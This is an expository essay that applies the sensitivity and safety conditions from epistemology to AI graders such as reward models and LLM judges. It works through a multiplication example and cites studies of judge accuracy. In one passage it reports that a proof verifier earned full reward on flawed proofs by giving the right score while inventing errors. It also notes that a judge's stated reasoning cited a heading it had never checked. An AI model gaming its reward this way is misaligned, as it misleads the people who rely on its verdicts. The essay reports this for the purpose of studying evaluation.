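# Sensitivity and safety conditions applied to a grader's correct verdicts

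## Graders, verdicts and being right by luck

A grader is anything that issues a verdict on whether a response is correct, or on which of two responses is better. Companies that train language models use graders to decide which outputs to reward, researchers use them to score models on tests, and a system that produces many candidate answers may use one to pick which to return. People mostly judge a grader by how often its verdicts are right. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge, distinguishes being right from knowing, and its sensitivity and safety conditions are meant to capture part of the difference. A grader's correct acceptance of a response is sensitive if the grader would have rejected the response had it been wrong, and safe if the grader could not easily have accepted a wrong one.

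### Kinds of grader and what their verdicts claim

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a question and a response and outputs a number. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the main designs in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. An outcome reward model learns from one label per solution, right or wrong, and gives the whole solution one score. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps and scores each step. In the paper's experiments, a solution's score was its lowest step score. Either design can output its number directly or write out its checking and end with "Yes" or "No". Some outcome reward models learn from people's preferences between responses instead of right-or-wrong labels (*AgentV-RL*, 2026).

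A general-purpose language model can also grade without special training if it is given the question and the response in a prompt and asked for a verdict. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). People grade too. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), mathematical experts scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a verifier on those scores. Experts then assessed the finished system's best competition proofs.

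In the basic case, a verdict claims that the submitted response is correct. Sometimes the wording makes this explicit, as when the outcome verifier in *ScalePRM* (2025) answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Other graders need a rule for turning their output into a verdict. Lee and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a verdict of "correct". The judge prompt in *$V_1$* (2026) sets a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 means certainly correct, 5 borderline and 1 certainly incorrect. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a proof verifier lists the errors it finds, and an empty list counts as the verdict that the proof is correct. Changing the rule can change the verdict even when the network's output stays the same. For example, a response that scores 0.7 is accepted with a cut-off of 0.5 but rejected with a cut-off of 0.9. Whether "the grader" would have accepted a wrong response therefore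 depends on both the network and the rule.

Pairwise preferences need more care, because a verdict that one response is better amounts to a claim about correctness only if one response is correct and the other wrong. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two responses to a request was better. In one of their examples, a request for short advertisements, the human expert preferred response B although it had left out something the user asked for. It was true that B was better, but it would have been hard to call it correct.

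### Three graders and one multiplication

Suppose three graders see work on a multiplication problem, 17 × 24. The response calculates 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, adds them, and gives the correct answer, 408, on a clear final line. Its counterpart has the same layout and length, but the last addition is wrong and the final line reads 418.

| Grader | How it reaches its verdict | Response ending in 408 | Response ending in 418 |
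| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recomputing grader | multiplies 17 by 24 and compares | accepts | rejects |
| Layout grader | accepts any tidy solution with a clear final line | accepts | accepts |
| Accept-all grader | accepts everything | accepts | accepts |

All three graders are right about the response ending in 408. The layout grader differs from the accept-all grader only in rejecting untidy work, even if the answer is 408.

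One might expect an ordinary test to expose the difference between them. Take 100 responses of which 95 are correct and tidy, and let two of the five wrong ones be messy. The recomputing grader gets 100 verdicts right, the layout grader 97 and the accept-all grader 95. In general,

accuracy = *b* × *a* + (1 − *b*) × *r*,

where *b* is the base rate (the share of correct responses among those the grader sees), *a* is the share of correct responses it accepts and *r* is the share of wrong responses it rejects. When *b* is close to 1, *r* barely counts, and *r* is where the three graders differ. (Statisticians call *a* "sensitivity". The philosophers' condition of that name is about what happens when the response is wrong.)

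Real graders show the same pattern. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and compared the verdicts with human labels for the feedback that six of the models had written. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge at exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, while a grader that accepts everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, rejecting 53.5% of it, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, so the formula gives it an accuracy of about 82%, also below that of the accept-all grader. These are models from 2025 and earlier on a single task, and newer judges may do better, but the arithmetic holds for any grader.

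The problem also affects anything measured with the grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that if a judge calls every response correct, the model being scored gets a perfect mark, whatever the model's true accuracy.

### Right by luck

The idea that a true belief can fall short of knowledge is at least as old as Plato. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes jurors whom a clever speaker talks into a belief that happens to be true, and he denies that they know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives a simpler example in which William flips a coin, becomes confident for no reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right.

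In an example that goes back to Bertrand Russell, a clock has stopped at ten past three. Someone who looks at it at ten past three forms a true belief about the time in an ordinary way, but she does not know the time, because the clock would have shown ten past three at any hour. Similarly, the accept-all grader is right when it accepts a correct answer, but it would also have accepted an incorrect one.

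William had no reason for his belief, so it doesn't count as knowledge under the traditional definition, justified true belief. Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples to that definition in 1963. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* adds that Jones has always owned one and gave Smith a lift in a Ford that morning. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones has just sold the car and is driving a rental, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. So Smith's belief is true only because of where Brown is, which his evidence had nothing to do with. Nearly every epistemologist who has considered the case denies that Smith knows, even though his belief is true and he has good reasons for it.

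The layout grader is in a similar position. It judges solutions by their presentation, but its verdict is true because of the arithmetic. The parallel is loose, because tidy solutions may well be right more often than messy ones, whereas Jones's car has no bearing on where Brown is. This is one reason to want a more exact test than "it was just luck".

Some luck is compatible with knowledge. Mylan Engel distinguishes luck in having one's evidence from luck in being right given that evidence. A bank teller who happens to look up as a robber's mask slips, and sees the bank's president, is lucky to have that evidence, but she knows who the robber is. Someone who checks 17 × 24 because a calculator happened to be within reach is also lucky only in having the evidence.

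After Gettier, epistemologists tried adding further requirements for knowledge (no false premises, no hidden fact that would overturn the evidence, a suitable causal link to the fact), but new counterexamples kept appearing. Sensitivity and safety are later proposals, based on what would have happened if things had been a little different.

Philosophers usually put this in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and it is close to the actual one if little would have had to change to bring it about. A world where the solver slips in the last addition and hands in 418 is close, since that sort of slip happens all the time. One where an intruder rewrote the grader's code overnight is normally much further away. Nothing here requires believing that other worlds exist somewhere; "nearby case" will do as well, for a situation that could easily have obtained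 in place of the actual one. (The product of 17 and 24 could not have been anything but 408. What could have been different is the response handed in, and the verdict is about the response.)

Philosophers have no agreed measure of closeness, and they also disagree about how many nearby failures make a true belief lucky. On Mark Heller's account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, one failure is enough if it occurs in a world that the context makes relevant. Duncan Pritchard counts a true belief as lucky only if it is false in most of the nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way. So when we ask what the layout grader would have done with 418, we have to keep its method fixed and assume that it still looks at layout and has not been told to multiply.

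### Whether the grader knows, and whether its user does

The discussion so far has treated a grader's verdict as if it were a belief, but whether a grader can have beliefs is disputed. Most epistemologists hold that knowing something requires believing it. Colin Radford argued in 1966 that it doesn't, using the example of a nervous quiz contestant who keeps giving correct answers but thinks he is guessing. Radford held that the contestant knows the answers without believing them.

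In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and showed that whether a model knows something can depend on the definition used. A small model, Llama-3-8B, answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do. The model does not know that platypuses are mammals under a strict definition, which requires a believer to accept what follows from the belief and nothing that contradicts it. It does know this under a definition that requires a true belief with a justification, because it could explain the classification step by step. The researchers also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes.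 Asked whether models could know in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes.

Later work has tried to measure belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three settings, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models and much less often for weaker ones. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, read degrees of belief from the internal activity of 12 models and found that beliefs with less support from a model's other commitments usually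 shifted more when challenged in conversation.

Interpretationists hold that having a belief is just behaving as a rational holder of that belief would. If they are right, results like Smolin and Wilder's are strong evidence that the models have beliefs, but the results don't establish that interpretationism is correct. Sceptics start from how the models are trained. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that training to predict tokens (the fragments of text a model works with) could at most produce beliefs about correlations between tokens, in which case a judge trained this way would have no beliefs about multiplication. The evidence also covers only some graders. Smolin and Wilder's method compares many different outputs about the same case, so it can't be applied to a reward model that emits a single number. Coherence also doesn't guarantee truth, since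 a layout grader could consistently hold that 418 is correct.

Both conditions can be applied without settling this dispute. If a thermometer shows 20 °C in a room at 20 °C, we can ask whether it would have shown 20 had the room been colder, and whether it could easily have shown 20 in a room at 15. A thermometer with its needle jammed at 20 fails both tests. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) mentions that some versions of interpretationism might credit thermometers with beliefs, but we can fault the jammed one without assuming that. We only need to replace "believes" in the philosophers' wording with "shows", or, for a grader, with "accepts". *The Polite Liar* (2025) takes a similar approach to language models generally, assessing their outputs as claims to knowledge without attributing mental states to them.

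The question about the user does need a believer. Suppose a teacher reads the grader's verdict and comes to believe that the response is correct. Does she know it? If the verdict is all she has to go on, her belief is no better connected to the arithmetic than the grader is. With the accept-all grader, she is like someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock. But a teacher who has done the multiplication herself knows that 408 is right, however bad her grader is. Another teacher, who would have passed the response even if the recomputing grader had rejected it, gains nothing from having a good grader, because her method includes what she does with its verdicts.

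### Bad reasoning in the answer and in the verdict

"Right for the wrong reasons" can describe the solver or the grader. Suppose a solver computes 17 × 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58, then adding these to get 408. The two errors cancel, so the answer is right. Shao and colleagues cite this possibility as a reason not to train models on final answers alone. A grader that recomputes the product will accept the response. *$V_1$* prompts its judge to grade only the final answer, and by that standard the verdict is correct. If the claim is that the whole solution is sound, the verdict is false.

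Sensitivity and safety, applied to verdicts, concern the grader's side. There the response may be flawless and the verdict true while the grader got to it badly, as the layout grader does with 408. In the advertisement example from Wang and colleagues, the user had set a limit of 100 characters, and OpenAI's o3-mini picked the same response as the human expert. Among the reasons it gave was that the response carried the heading "Under 100 Characters". It had not checked the length. (A stated reason need not be what produced the verdict, so this is a clue to the method and no more.)

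A grader can also correctly reject a proof for the wrong reasons. Shao and colleagues noticed that their verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score while inventing errors. They trained a second model to check whether the reported errors existed, and made the verifier's reward depend on that check as well. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the second model also measured that quality, so the size of the gain is somewhat uncertain. The verifier's accuracy at predicting proof scores stayed the same.

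## Sensitivity: would the grader have rejected a wrong answer?

Robert Nozick published the best-known sensitivity account of knowledge in 1981. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged reprint, gives four conditions for a person S to know a claim p:

1. p is true.
2. S believes p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe p.
4. If p were true, S would believe p.

Later writers call condition 3 sensitivity and condition 4 adherence. A belief that meets both "tracks the truth", in Nozick's phrase.

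Condition 3 deals with Gettier cases such as Smith's belief that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. If Brown had been somewhere else, Smith would still have believed it because of his evidence about Jones, so he doesn't know it.

The sensitivity condition concerns what would have happened if p had been false. More remote possibilities, such as the intruder who rewrites the grader's code, don't matter. If the response to 17 × 24 had been wrong, it would have been because the solver slipped, and the grader would have caught the error by recomputing the answer. Its acceptance of 408 is therefore sensitive.

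Nozick added condition 4 because of cases like this one. A man floats in a tank while scientists stimulate his brain, and they happen to give him the belief that he is floating in a tank. If he weren't in the tank, he wouldn't believe it, so condition 3 holds. But he doesn't know he is in a tank, because the scientists could as easily have given him some other belief while he floated there.

Adherence is more controversial than sensitivity. Condition 4 is about a true claim that S believes, and on the standard semantics a conditional with two true halves is automatically true. Nozick avoids this by requiring S to believe p in nearby situations where p is still true as well. Topey, in *Saving Sensitivity*, sides with the critics who think adherence has no bearing on whether a belief is true by luck. Either way, people who use graders have reason to care about adherence, because a grader that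 lacks it will turn down good work.

### Holding the method fixed

The four conditions give the wrong result in a case Nozick raised. A grandmother sees her grandson walking about and believes he is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. Her belief fails condition 3, yet she knows he is well because she is looking at him.

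Nozick's solution was to bring in the method by which she formed the belief. Clarke, Adams and Barker (2017), in *Methods Matter*, set out the revised version. S must believe p by some method M, and the two conditionals become:

- If p were false and S used M to decide whether p, S would not come to believe p by M.
- If p were true and S used M to decide whether p, S would come to believe p by M.

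The grandmother's method is looking at her grandson. If he had been ill and she had looked at him, she would have seen that he was ill. What her family would have told her is irrelevant.

The same thing can happen to a grader. Suppose a school uses the recomputing grader, but an assistant steps in whenever a pupil is about to fail and passes the work himself. A pupil who wrote 418 would still have passed. That is a fault in the school's arrangements, but it doesn't make the grader's acceptance of 408 any worse.

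When a grader accepts a response, p is the proposition that the response is correct. The verdict is sensitive if the grader, using the same method, would not have accepted the response had it been wrong. Declining to give a verdict counts as not accepting it. The verdict is adherent if the grader would still have accepted the response under slightly different circumstances where it remained correct, for instance if the working had been in another order.

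When a grader rejects a response, p is "this response is wrong", and the two conditions swap roles. A rejection is sensitive if the grader would not have rejected the response had it been correct, and adherent if the grader would still have rejected it had it been wrong in a slightly different way. The table applies these conditions to the three graders from the multiplication example. The accepted response is the tidy one ending in 408, and the rejected response is an untidy one ending in 418.

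| Grader | Acceptance sensitive? | Acceptance adherent? | Rejection sensitive? | Rejection adherent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recomputing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Layout | no | only if the solver would still have been tidy | no | only if the solver would still have been untidy |
| Accept-all | no | yes | never rejects | never rejects |

The accept-all grader has perfect adherence, because it would always accept a correct response, but it has no sensitivity, because it would accept a wrong one too. Likewise, if a grader rejects everything, its rejections are perfectly adherent but never sensitive. Most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested were closer to the accept-all grader.

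### Claims that follow from a correct verdict

If someone knows one claim, sees that it implies a second, and believes the second for that reason, it seems that she must also know the second. Philosophers call this principle closure. Nozick accepted that his account violates it, and thought this explained how we can know ordinary things without being able to rule out a sceptic's fantasies. For example, being born in a particular city implies being born on earth. But if someone hadn't been born in that city, she would have been born in another one, which is very different from not having been born on earth, and her beliefs in the two situations might differ just as much.

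A grader that checks products by casting out nines shows this. For 17 × 24, it adds up the digits of each number until a single digit is left, which gives 8 and 6. It multiplies these to get 48, which reduces to 12 and then to 3, and it accepts any answer that also reduces to 3. So it accepts the right answer, 408, and rejects 418, which reduces to 4. But it would also accept 480, which is the right answer with two digits swapped.

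Suppose the slip the solver could most easily have made leads to 418. Then the grader's verdict that the response is correct is sensitive, because the grader would have rejected 418. Suppose the grader also infers that the response is not a well-presented error, meaning a tidy wrong answer that casting out nines misses. This conclusion is not sensitive, because if the response had been an error of that kind, such as a tidy 480, the grader would have accepted it and drawn the same inference. So on Nozick's account the grader can know that the response is correct without knowing that it isn't a well-presented error.

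I'd call that a point in favour of the account, were it not for what comes with it.

 

The result has a respectable defence. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* describes Fred Dretske's example of a zoo visitor who sees a zebra. She knows that it is a zebra, and if it is a zebra, it isn't a mule disguised as one. But a well-disguised mule would have looked the same to her and she has run no tests, so Dretske denied that she can learn by inference that it isn't a disguised mule. The grader has likewise done nothing to rule out 480.

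But the inference is hard to block. From "this is correct", the grader can infer "either this is correct or it is not a well-presented error". Since no correct answer is an error, that is logically equivalent to "this is not a well-presented error". Nozick held that both steps, adding an "or" and replacing a claim with an equivalent one, preserve knowledge. As Alspector-Kelly points out, this makes his account inconsistent, because the grader would then have the knowledge Nozick meant to deny.

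It also sounds absurd to say "I know this answer is correct, but I don't know whether it's an error that my check misses". Alspector-Kelly replies that such statements are odd mainly in the first person. In his example, his wife has read the timetable and knows when the train leaves, but only he has asked the ticket agent whether the timetable has changed. He can say without absurdity that she knows the departure time but doesn't know that the timetable is still current. A teacher who has ruled out swapped digits herself could say something similar about her grader.

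Saul Kripke's red barn case is a harder problem for sensitivity. A traveller drives through a region with real barns and convincing fakes, where only the real barns are red. She sees a red barn. If it hadn't been a red barn, it wouldn't have looked like one, so her belief that it is a red barn is sensitive. But if it hadn't been a barn, it would have been a fake of another colour, and she would still have believed it was a barn. By the sensitivity test, then, she knows that it is a red barn but doesn't know that it is a barn.

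In a hypothetical class, the pupils with calculators write in green ink and are always right, while the others write in blue, just as tidily, and are often wrong. The layout grader, which now also reports ink colour, accepts a green solution ending in 408. The verdict "This is a correct solution in green ink" is sensitive, because if it had been false, the ink would have been blue and the grader would have reported blue ink. But "This is a correct solution" is insensitive, because a wrong solution would have been tidy and in blue, and the grader would still have accepted it.

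One reply is that sensitivity depends on what the belief is based on. If the traveller infers "it's a barn" from "it's a red barn", she would not have had that premise in front of a fake, so both beliefs are sensitive on their actual basis. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* develops a view of this kind, which requires a person's reasons to be sensitive, and claims that it preserves closure. Alspector-Kelly objects that the reply preserves closure by counting both beliefs as knowledge, when intuitively the traveller knows neither claim because she has no idea that red barns can't be fakes. The layout grader likewise has no information about what green ink means.

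Another repair comes from *Sensitivity*, a chapter of the book *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*. Suppose someone believes "I have a headache and I have all my limbs" solely because her head hurts. In the closest situation where this is false, she has no headache and wouldn't believe it. Her belief is therefore sensitive, but it isn't knowledge. The chapter proposes that a person knows an "and" claim only if she believes each part sensitively. Under this condition, the layout grader no longer counts as knowing that the solution is correct and in green ink.

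The repair matters for graders that give combined verdicts. A code grader might run a program's tests and report that the program works and is secure. If the most likely way for that report to be false is that the program fails a test, the combined verdict is sensitive even though the grader never checked security. The repair's drawback is that a person can know that an animal is a zebra but be unable to know, on the same evidence, that it is a zebra and not a disguised mule, even though the two claims are equivalent.

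### Verdicts based on a track record

Ernest Sosa's counterexample is about ordinary predictions. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment building and a little later believes that it is in the basement. He is right, and the chute is very reliable, so he seems to know it. But he would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged on the way down. Melchior (2021), in *Sensitivity and Inductive Knowledge Revisited*, pairs this with an example of Jonathan Vogel's in which sixty golfers are about to play a difficult hole. A spectator is sure that not all sixty will get a hole-in-one. He seems to know this too, but he would have believed it even if all sixty had been about to get one.

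A grader might accept a response without reading it because the solver got its last 10,000 multiplications right. If this answer had been wrong, the solver's record would have been the same and the grader would still have accepted it. Its verdict therefore fails the sensitivity condition, just as the accept-all grader's does. But if Ernie knows where his rubbish is, it is hard to see why this grader's verdict shouldn't count as knowledge too.

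Kelly Becker accepts that such beliefs are insensitive and denies that they are knowledge. On his view, Ernie knows only that the bag is very probably in the basement, and the grader would be entitled to say only that the answer is very probably correct. Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, finds this implausible because we ordinarily think we know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not just that it probably will. The restriction seems easier to accept for a grader, which can report a probability if its user wants one.

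Kevin Wallbridge argues instead that Ernie's belief is sensitive. He suggests that a snag would be a small miracle, so if the bag were not in the basement, the more likely reason would be something earlier, such as a sign telling Ernie that the chute was full. In that case, Ernie would never have dropped the bag. Philosophers call this a backtracking reading because it allows the past to differ too. For the grader, it would mean that a solver who got this answer wrong might have been getting answers wrong for weeks, and those errors would have been in the record.

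Melchior replies that neither reading gives uniform results. Carl has seen many black ravens and infers that the next one is black. If it weren't, it would be a rare albino, and the ravens he had seen would still have been black, so his belief is insensitive even if we let the past vary. But a belief that a particular blackbird is still black, because it has always been black so far, is sensitive if we let the past vary. Similarly, a grader might trust a new solver because 50 others of the same make were reliable, or trust a solver because of its own past. The two inferences may be equally good, and it would be strange if only one of them could give knowledge. One possible solution is to require sensitivity for checking a claim but not for knowing it.

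### "My verdict is not mistaken"

Sosa and Vogel raise a further objection, which concerns beliefs about one's own beliefs. Topey gives the example "I don't falsely believe I have hands". This is false only if I believe I have hands and have none. In that situation I would still take my belief to be true. So the belief in Topey's example is insensitive, even though the belief that I have hands is sensitive.

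Let A be "the grader accepts the response" and C be "the response is correct". "My acceptance is not mistaken" means not-(A and not-C), which is false only when the grader has accepted a wrong response. Even then, a grader that checks its acceptance by the method it used to accept the response will find no mistake. The claim is therefore insensitive, however good the grader is. This applies to both the recomputing grader and the layout grader.

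The stronger claim "I accept this response and it is correct" (A and C) is sensitive. If it had been false because the response was wrong, the recomputing grader would have rejected the response and would not have made the claim. The weaker claim is not sensitive, even though it follows from the stronger one. Melchior called this the heterogeneity problem in *The heterogeneity problem for sensitivity accounts* (2015). Wallbridge denied that the two kinds of claim differ in sensitivity in this way, and Melchior defended the objection against him in *Sensitivity has Multiple Heterogeneity Problems* (2017).

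Some defenders of sensitivity accept the result and say that we don't know the weaker claim, but only think we do because we confuse it with the stronger one. Topey rejects this and suggests that responsiveness can pass from one belief to another. My having hands causes me to believe that I have them, and it also guarantees that I don't believe this falsely. I believe that I have hands and that I'm not mistaken about it on the same grounds, so the second belief is responsive to the facts through the first. On this view, the recomputing grader's claim not to be mistaken is acceptable because it rests on the multiplication, while the layout grader's claim has no such support.

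Even so, asking a grader to confirm its own verdict by the same method gives its user no evidence about whether it was right. Nor can a grader estimate its accuracy by marking its own verdicts, since it would find that it was right every time even if it had been wrong half the time. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping. Vogel argued that sensitivity rules out knowledge about the truth of one's own beliefs altogether, while Becker and Joe Salerno argued that it allows such knowledge. Melchior (2014), in *A generality problem for bootstrapping and sensitivity*, argues that both views are wrong because the results depend on how one words the belief and interprets the bootstrapping.

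### What counts as the grader's method

Nozick's examples leave open where in the conditional the fixed method belongs and how to describe it. Zhao takes up the first question. If the method goes in the "if" part, we look at the closest situation in which p is false and S uses M, and ask whether S believes p there. If it goes in the "then" part, we look at the closest situation in which p is false, whatever method S uses there, and ask whether S believes p by M. The original grandmother's belief is sensitive on both versions.

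Zhao then makes the grandmother's eyesight so bad that she could mistake a sick person for a healthy one. She no longer knows that her grandson is well. But her family would still keep him away if he were ill, so in the closest situation where he is ill she doesn't form her belief by looking. For that reason alone, her belief is sensitive on the "then" version. If her family wouldn't keep him away, her belief would be insensitive on that version, even though her eyesight would be just as bad. On the "if" version, her belief is correctly classed as insensitive in both cases, because we have to imagine her looking at him while he is ill.

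The rubbish chute case is the other way round. Ernie's method includes seeing the bag go down, so on the "if" version we imagine that he drops it and it snags, which makes his belief insensitive. On the "then" version, the closest situation without a bag in the basement may be one in which he was busy and never dropped it. He wouldn't use his method there, so his belief would be sensitive. Zhao concludes that no fixed place for the method handles every case, and that choosing the place case by case would be ad hoc. A defender could keep the "if" version and deny, as Becker does, that Ernie's belief is knowledge. Keeping the "if" version seems better for graders, since a grader shouldn't get credit for wrong answers it would never have seen.

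The second question is how to describe the method. Suppose a service runs one judge model with two prompts. It uses a quick prompt for long responses, and with that prompt the model accepts everything. It uses a careful prompt for short responses, and with that prompt the model accepts at once if there is a clear final line and otherwise does the multiplication. The model receives a short response with 408 on a clear final line and accepts it. If the solver had made a mistake, it would have produced a long, muddled response ending in 418, with no clear final line.

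| Description of the method | Sensitive, with the method in the "if" part? | Sensitive, with the method in the "then" part? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This model | no: it would have used the quick prompt and accepted | no: the same model would have accepted |
| This model with the careful prompt | yes: it would have multiplied and rejected | yes: it would not have used the careful prompt |
| Accepting because of a clear final line | no: it would have accepted any wrong answer with such a line | yes: there would have been no such line |

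The response, the model and the verdict are the same in every row. The last description faces a problem that Steven Luper raised for Nozick's account in general. Some methods can lead S to believe p but never to believe that p is false. "Accept because there is a clear final line" is one of these. With such a method in the "if" part, S believes p in every situation we are allowed to consider, so the belief can't be sensitive. This wrongly counts against good one-sided methods, such as accepting an answer because it matches a reliable key. We can fix this by describing the method as comparing the answer with the key, which can lead to acceptance or rejection.

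There may be no single right description, because someone deciding whether to deploy the model with other prompts needs to know about the model, while someone wondering about this verdict needs to know what drove it. When we call the verdict sensitive, we need to say what we are holding fixed.

A related dispute is about how much a method has to get right. John Williams and Neil Sinhababu imagine a clock that runs backwards between four and five o'clock, so it shows the right time only at 4:30. Someone wakes at exactly 4:30, looks at the clock and believes it is 4:30. If she had looked a minute later, she would have falsely believed it was 4:29, not that it was 4:30. Her belief therefore seems to be sensitive, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

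A grader could be in the same position if its answer key for 41 questions were printed in reverse order, so that only question 21 lined up with its own answer. If question 21 is 17 × 24, the grader accepts 408 and would have rejected 418, but it would misjudge nearly every other question. Clarke and colleagues reply that Nozick's condition requires a method that is reliable for a range of neighbouring beliefs, and that the clock's maker could easily have built it to show 4:30 at some other time. Williams answers that the condition applies to the single belief, not the method. On his reading, the grader's verdict on question 21 meets the condition.

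### Probabilities instead of conditionals

In *Tracking Truth* (2005), Sherrilyn Roush kept the idea of tracking but replaced Nozick's conditionals with conditional probabilities. For a grader that accepts a response, sensitivity then requires a low probability of accepting it given that it is wrong, and adherence requires a high probability of accepting it given that it is correct. In the notation of the accuracy formula, if the grader always either accepts or rejects, the first probability is 1 − *r* and the second is *a*.

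This removes the need to find the closest situation in which the response is wrong. Every way of being wrong counts, weighted by its probability, and tracking becomes a matter of degree that one can estimate from a sample. It also handles graders whose verdicts are partly random. If a language model would reject the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, the question "would it have accepted?" has no clear answer, but the model's acceptance probability is 0.1.

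Roush's account also allows more knowledge by inference. Zhao notes that it resembles a proposal on which an insensitive belief can still be knowledge if something the person knows implies it. The grader that casts out nines could then know that the response isn't a well-presented error, because this follows from the response being correct. That restores closure, but it credits the grader with knowledge about an error it can't detect. Track records remain a problem because the solver's past successes don't imply that the next answer is right, and a grader that relies on them alone accepts it with the same probability whether it is right or wrong. Roush, like Becker, says that in such cases one knows only that the outcome is very likely.

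The probabilities lose the link to the particular response. Suppose 95% of a solver's wrong answers are out by ten and the other 5% have two digits swapped. Casting out nines catches all of the first kind and none of the second, so *r* is 0.95. For a solver whose errors are all swapped digits, *r* is 0. Now suppose the first solver typed 408 in a hurry and very nearly entered 480. The acceptance of 408 is insensitive by Nozick's conditional, but the probability over all of that solver's work is still 0.95. We could calculate the probability for hurried answers only, but then we would have to decide which features of the case to hold fixed, which is the same problem as describing the method.

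## Safety: could the grader easily have accepted a wrong answer?

In 1999 Ernest Sosa, whose rubbish-chute example counts against sensitivity, proposed replacing it with safety. Sensitivity, Nozick's condition, depends on whether the grader would have accepted the response if it had been wrong, whereas safety depends on whether the response would be correct if the grader accepted it.

### Three versions of the condition

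Sosa's formula is that if S were to believe p, p would be true. On the standard semantics, any true belief automatically meets this condition, and adherence has the same problem. Sosa adopts Nozick's solution and requires p to be true in all close cases where S believes it by the same method.

Timothy Williamson wrote in 2000, "If one knows, one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case." He too allows no error in any close case, but he counts more cases as close. If S could easily have believed a slightly different claim on a slightly different basis, that claim must also be true.

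Duncan Pritchard's 2005 version requires the belief to be true in nearly all, if not all, nearby cases where S forms it in the same way. His later version requires truth in most nearby cases and in all the very close ones. The later version comes from his account of luck, on which someone is luckier if a sniper's bullet misses by a centimetre than if it misses by a metre. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares the three versions roughly as follows.

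| | Nearby cases where the belief must be true | What we hold fixed | Role of the condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sosa (1999) | all | the claim and the method | a requirement for knowledge |
| Williamson (2000) | all | the claim and the basis, but only roughly | describes knowledge without defining it |
| Pritchard (2005 and later) | nearly all; later, most nearby and all very close | the way of forming the belief; later, not the claim | part of a definition of knowledge |

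Pritchard wants to establish first that a belief is unsafe and then conclude that it isn't knowledge. Williamson thinks it is futile to try to define knowledge by listing its ingredients. On his view, whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we would say that the person knows. Sosa has since adopted a different account, on which a belief has to be true because of the believer's competence.

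A grader's acceptance of a response is safe if, in all (or nearly all) nearby cases where the grader accepts a response by the same method, the response is correct. Cases where it rejects the response or gives no verdict don't count against the acceptance.

The choice between "all" and "nearly all" matters when many verdicts are combined. Suppose a grader accepts 1,000 answers, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. If safety allows a small risk, each acceptance may be safe, but the chance that all 1,000 are right is only about 37%. Williamson therefore takes safety to mean no risk in any close case. Someone who is safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anyone else is safe from being shot, but this doesn't hold if "safe" allows a small risk from each person, because those risks can add up to a large one.

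The drawback is that a claim's safety doesn't always match its probability. If the cases where this grader errs are close, none of its acceptances is safe. If they aren't close, even the claim that it made no mistake in 1,000 acceptances can be safe, although it was unlikely to be true.

### Why safety is not sensitivity turned round

In elementary logic, "if not p, then S does not believe p" is equivalent by contraposition to "if S believes p, then p". Contraposition fails for conditionals about what would have happened. In an example of David Lewis's, Olga went to a party and Boris didn't. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. But the contrapositive, "if Olga had not gone, Boris would still have stayed away", is false, because he would have gone.

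To test sensitivity, we check only the closest case in which the response is wrong, however remote that case is. To test safety, we check every nearby case in which the grader accepts, and ignore remote ones. An acceptance can therefore pass either test and fail the other. In each cell below, the grader has accepted the response ending in 408.

| | Sensitive | Insensitive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Safe** | Recomputing grader | Accept-all grader behind a filter that removes wrong answers |
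| **Unsafe** | Grader that casts out nines, when the solver could easily have swapped two digits | Layout grader, when the solver could easily have made a tidy mistake |

The recomputing grader would reject 418, 480 or any other wrong answer, so its acceptance is safe and sensitive. The layout grader would have accepted a neatly presented 418, an error that could easily have occurred, so its acceptance is neither safe nor sensitive.

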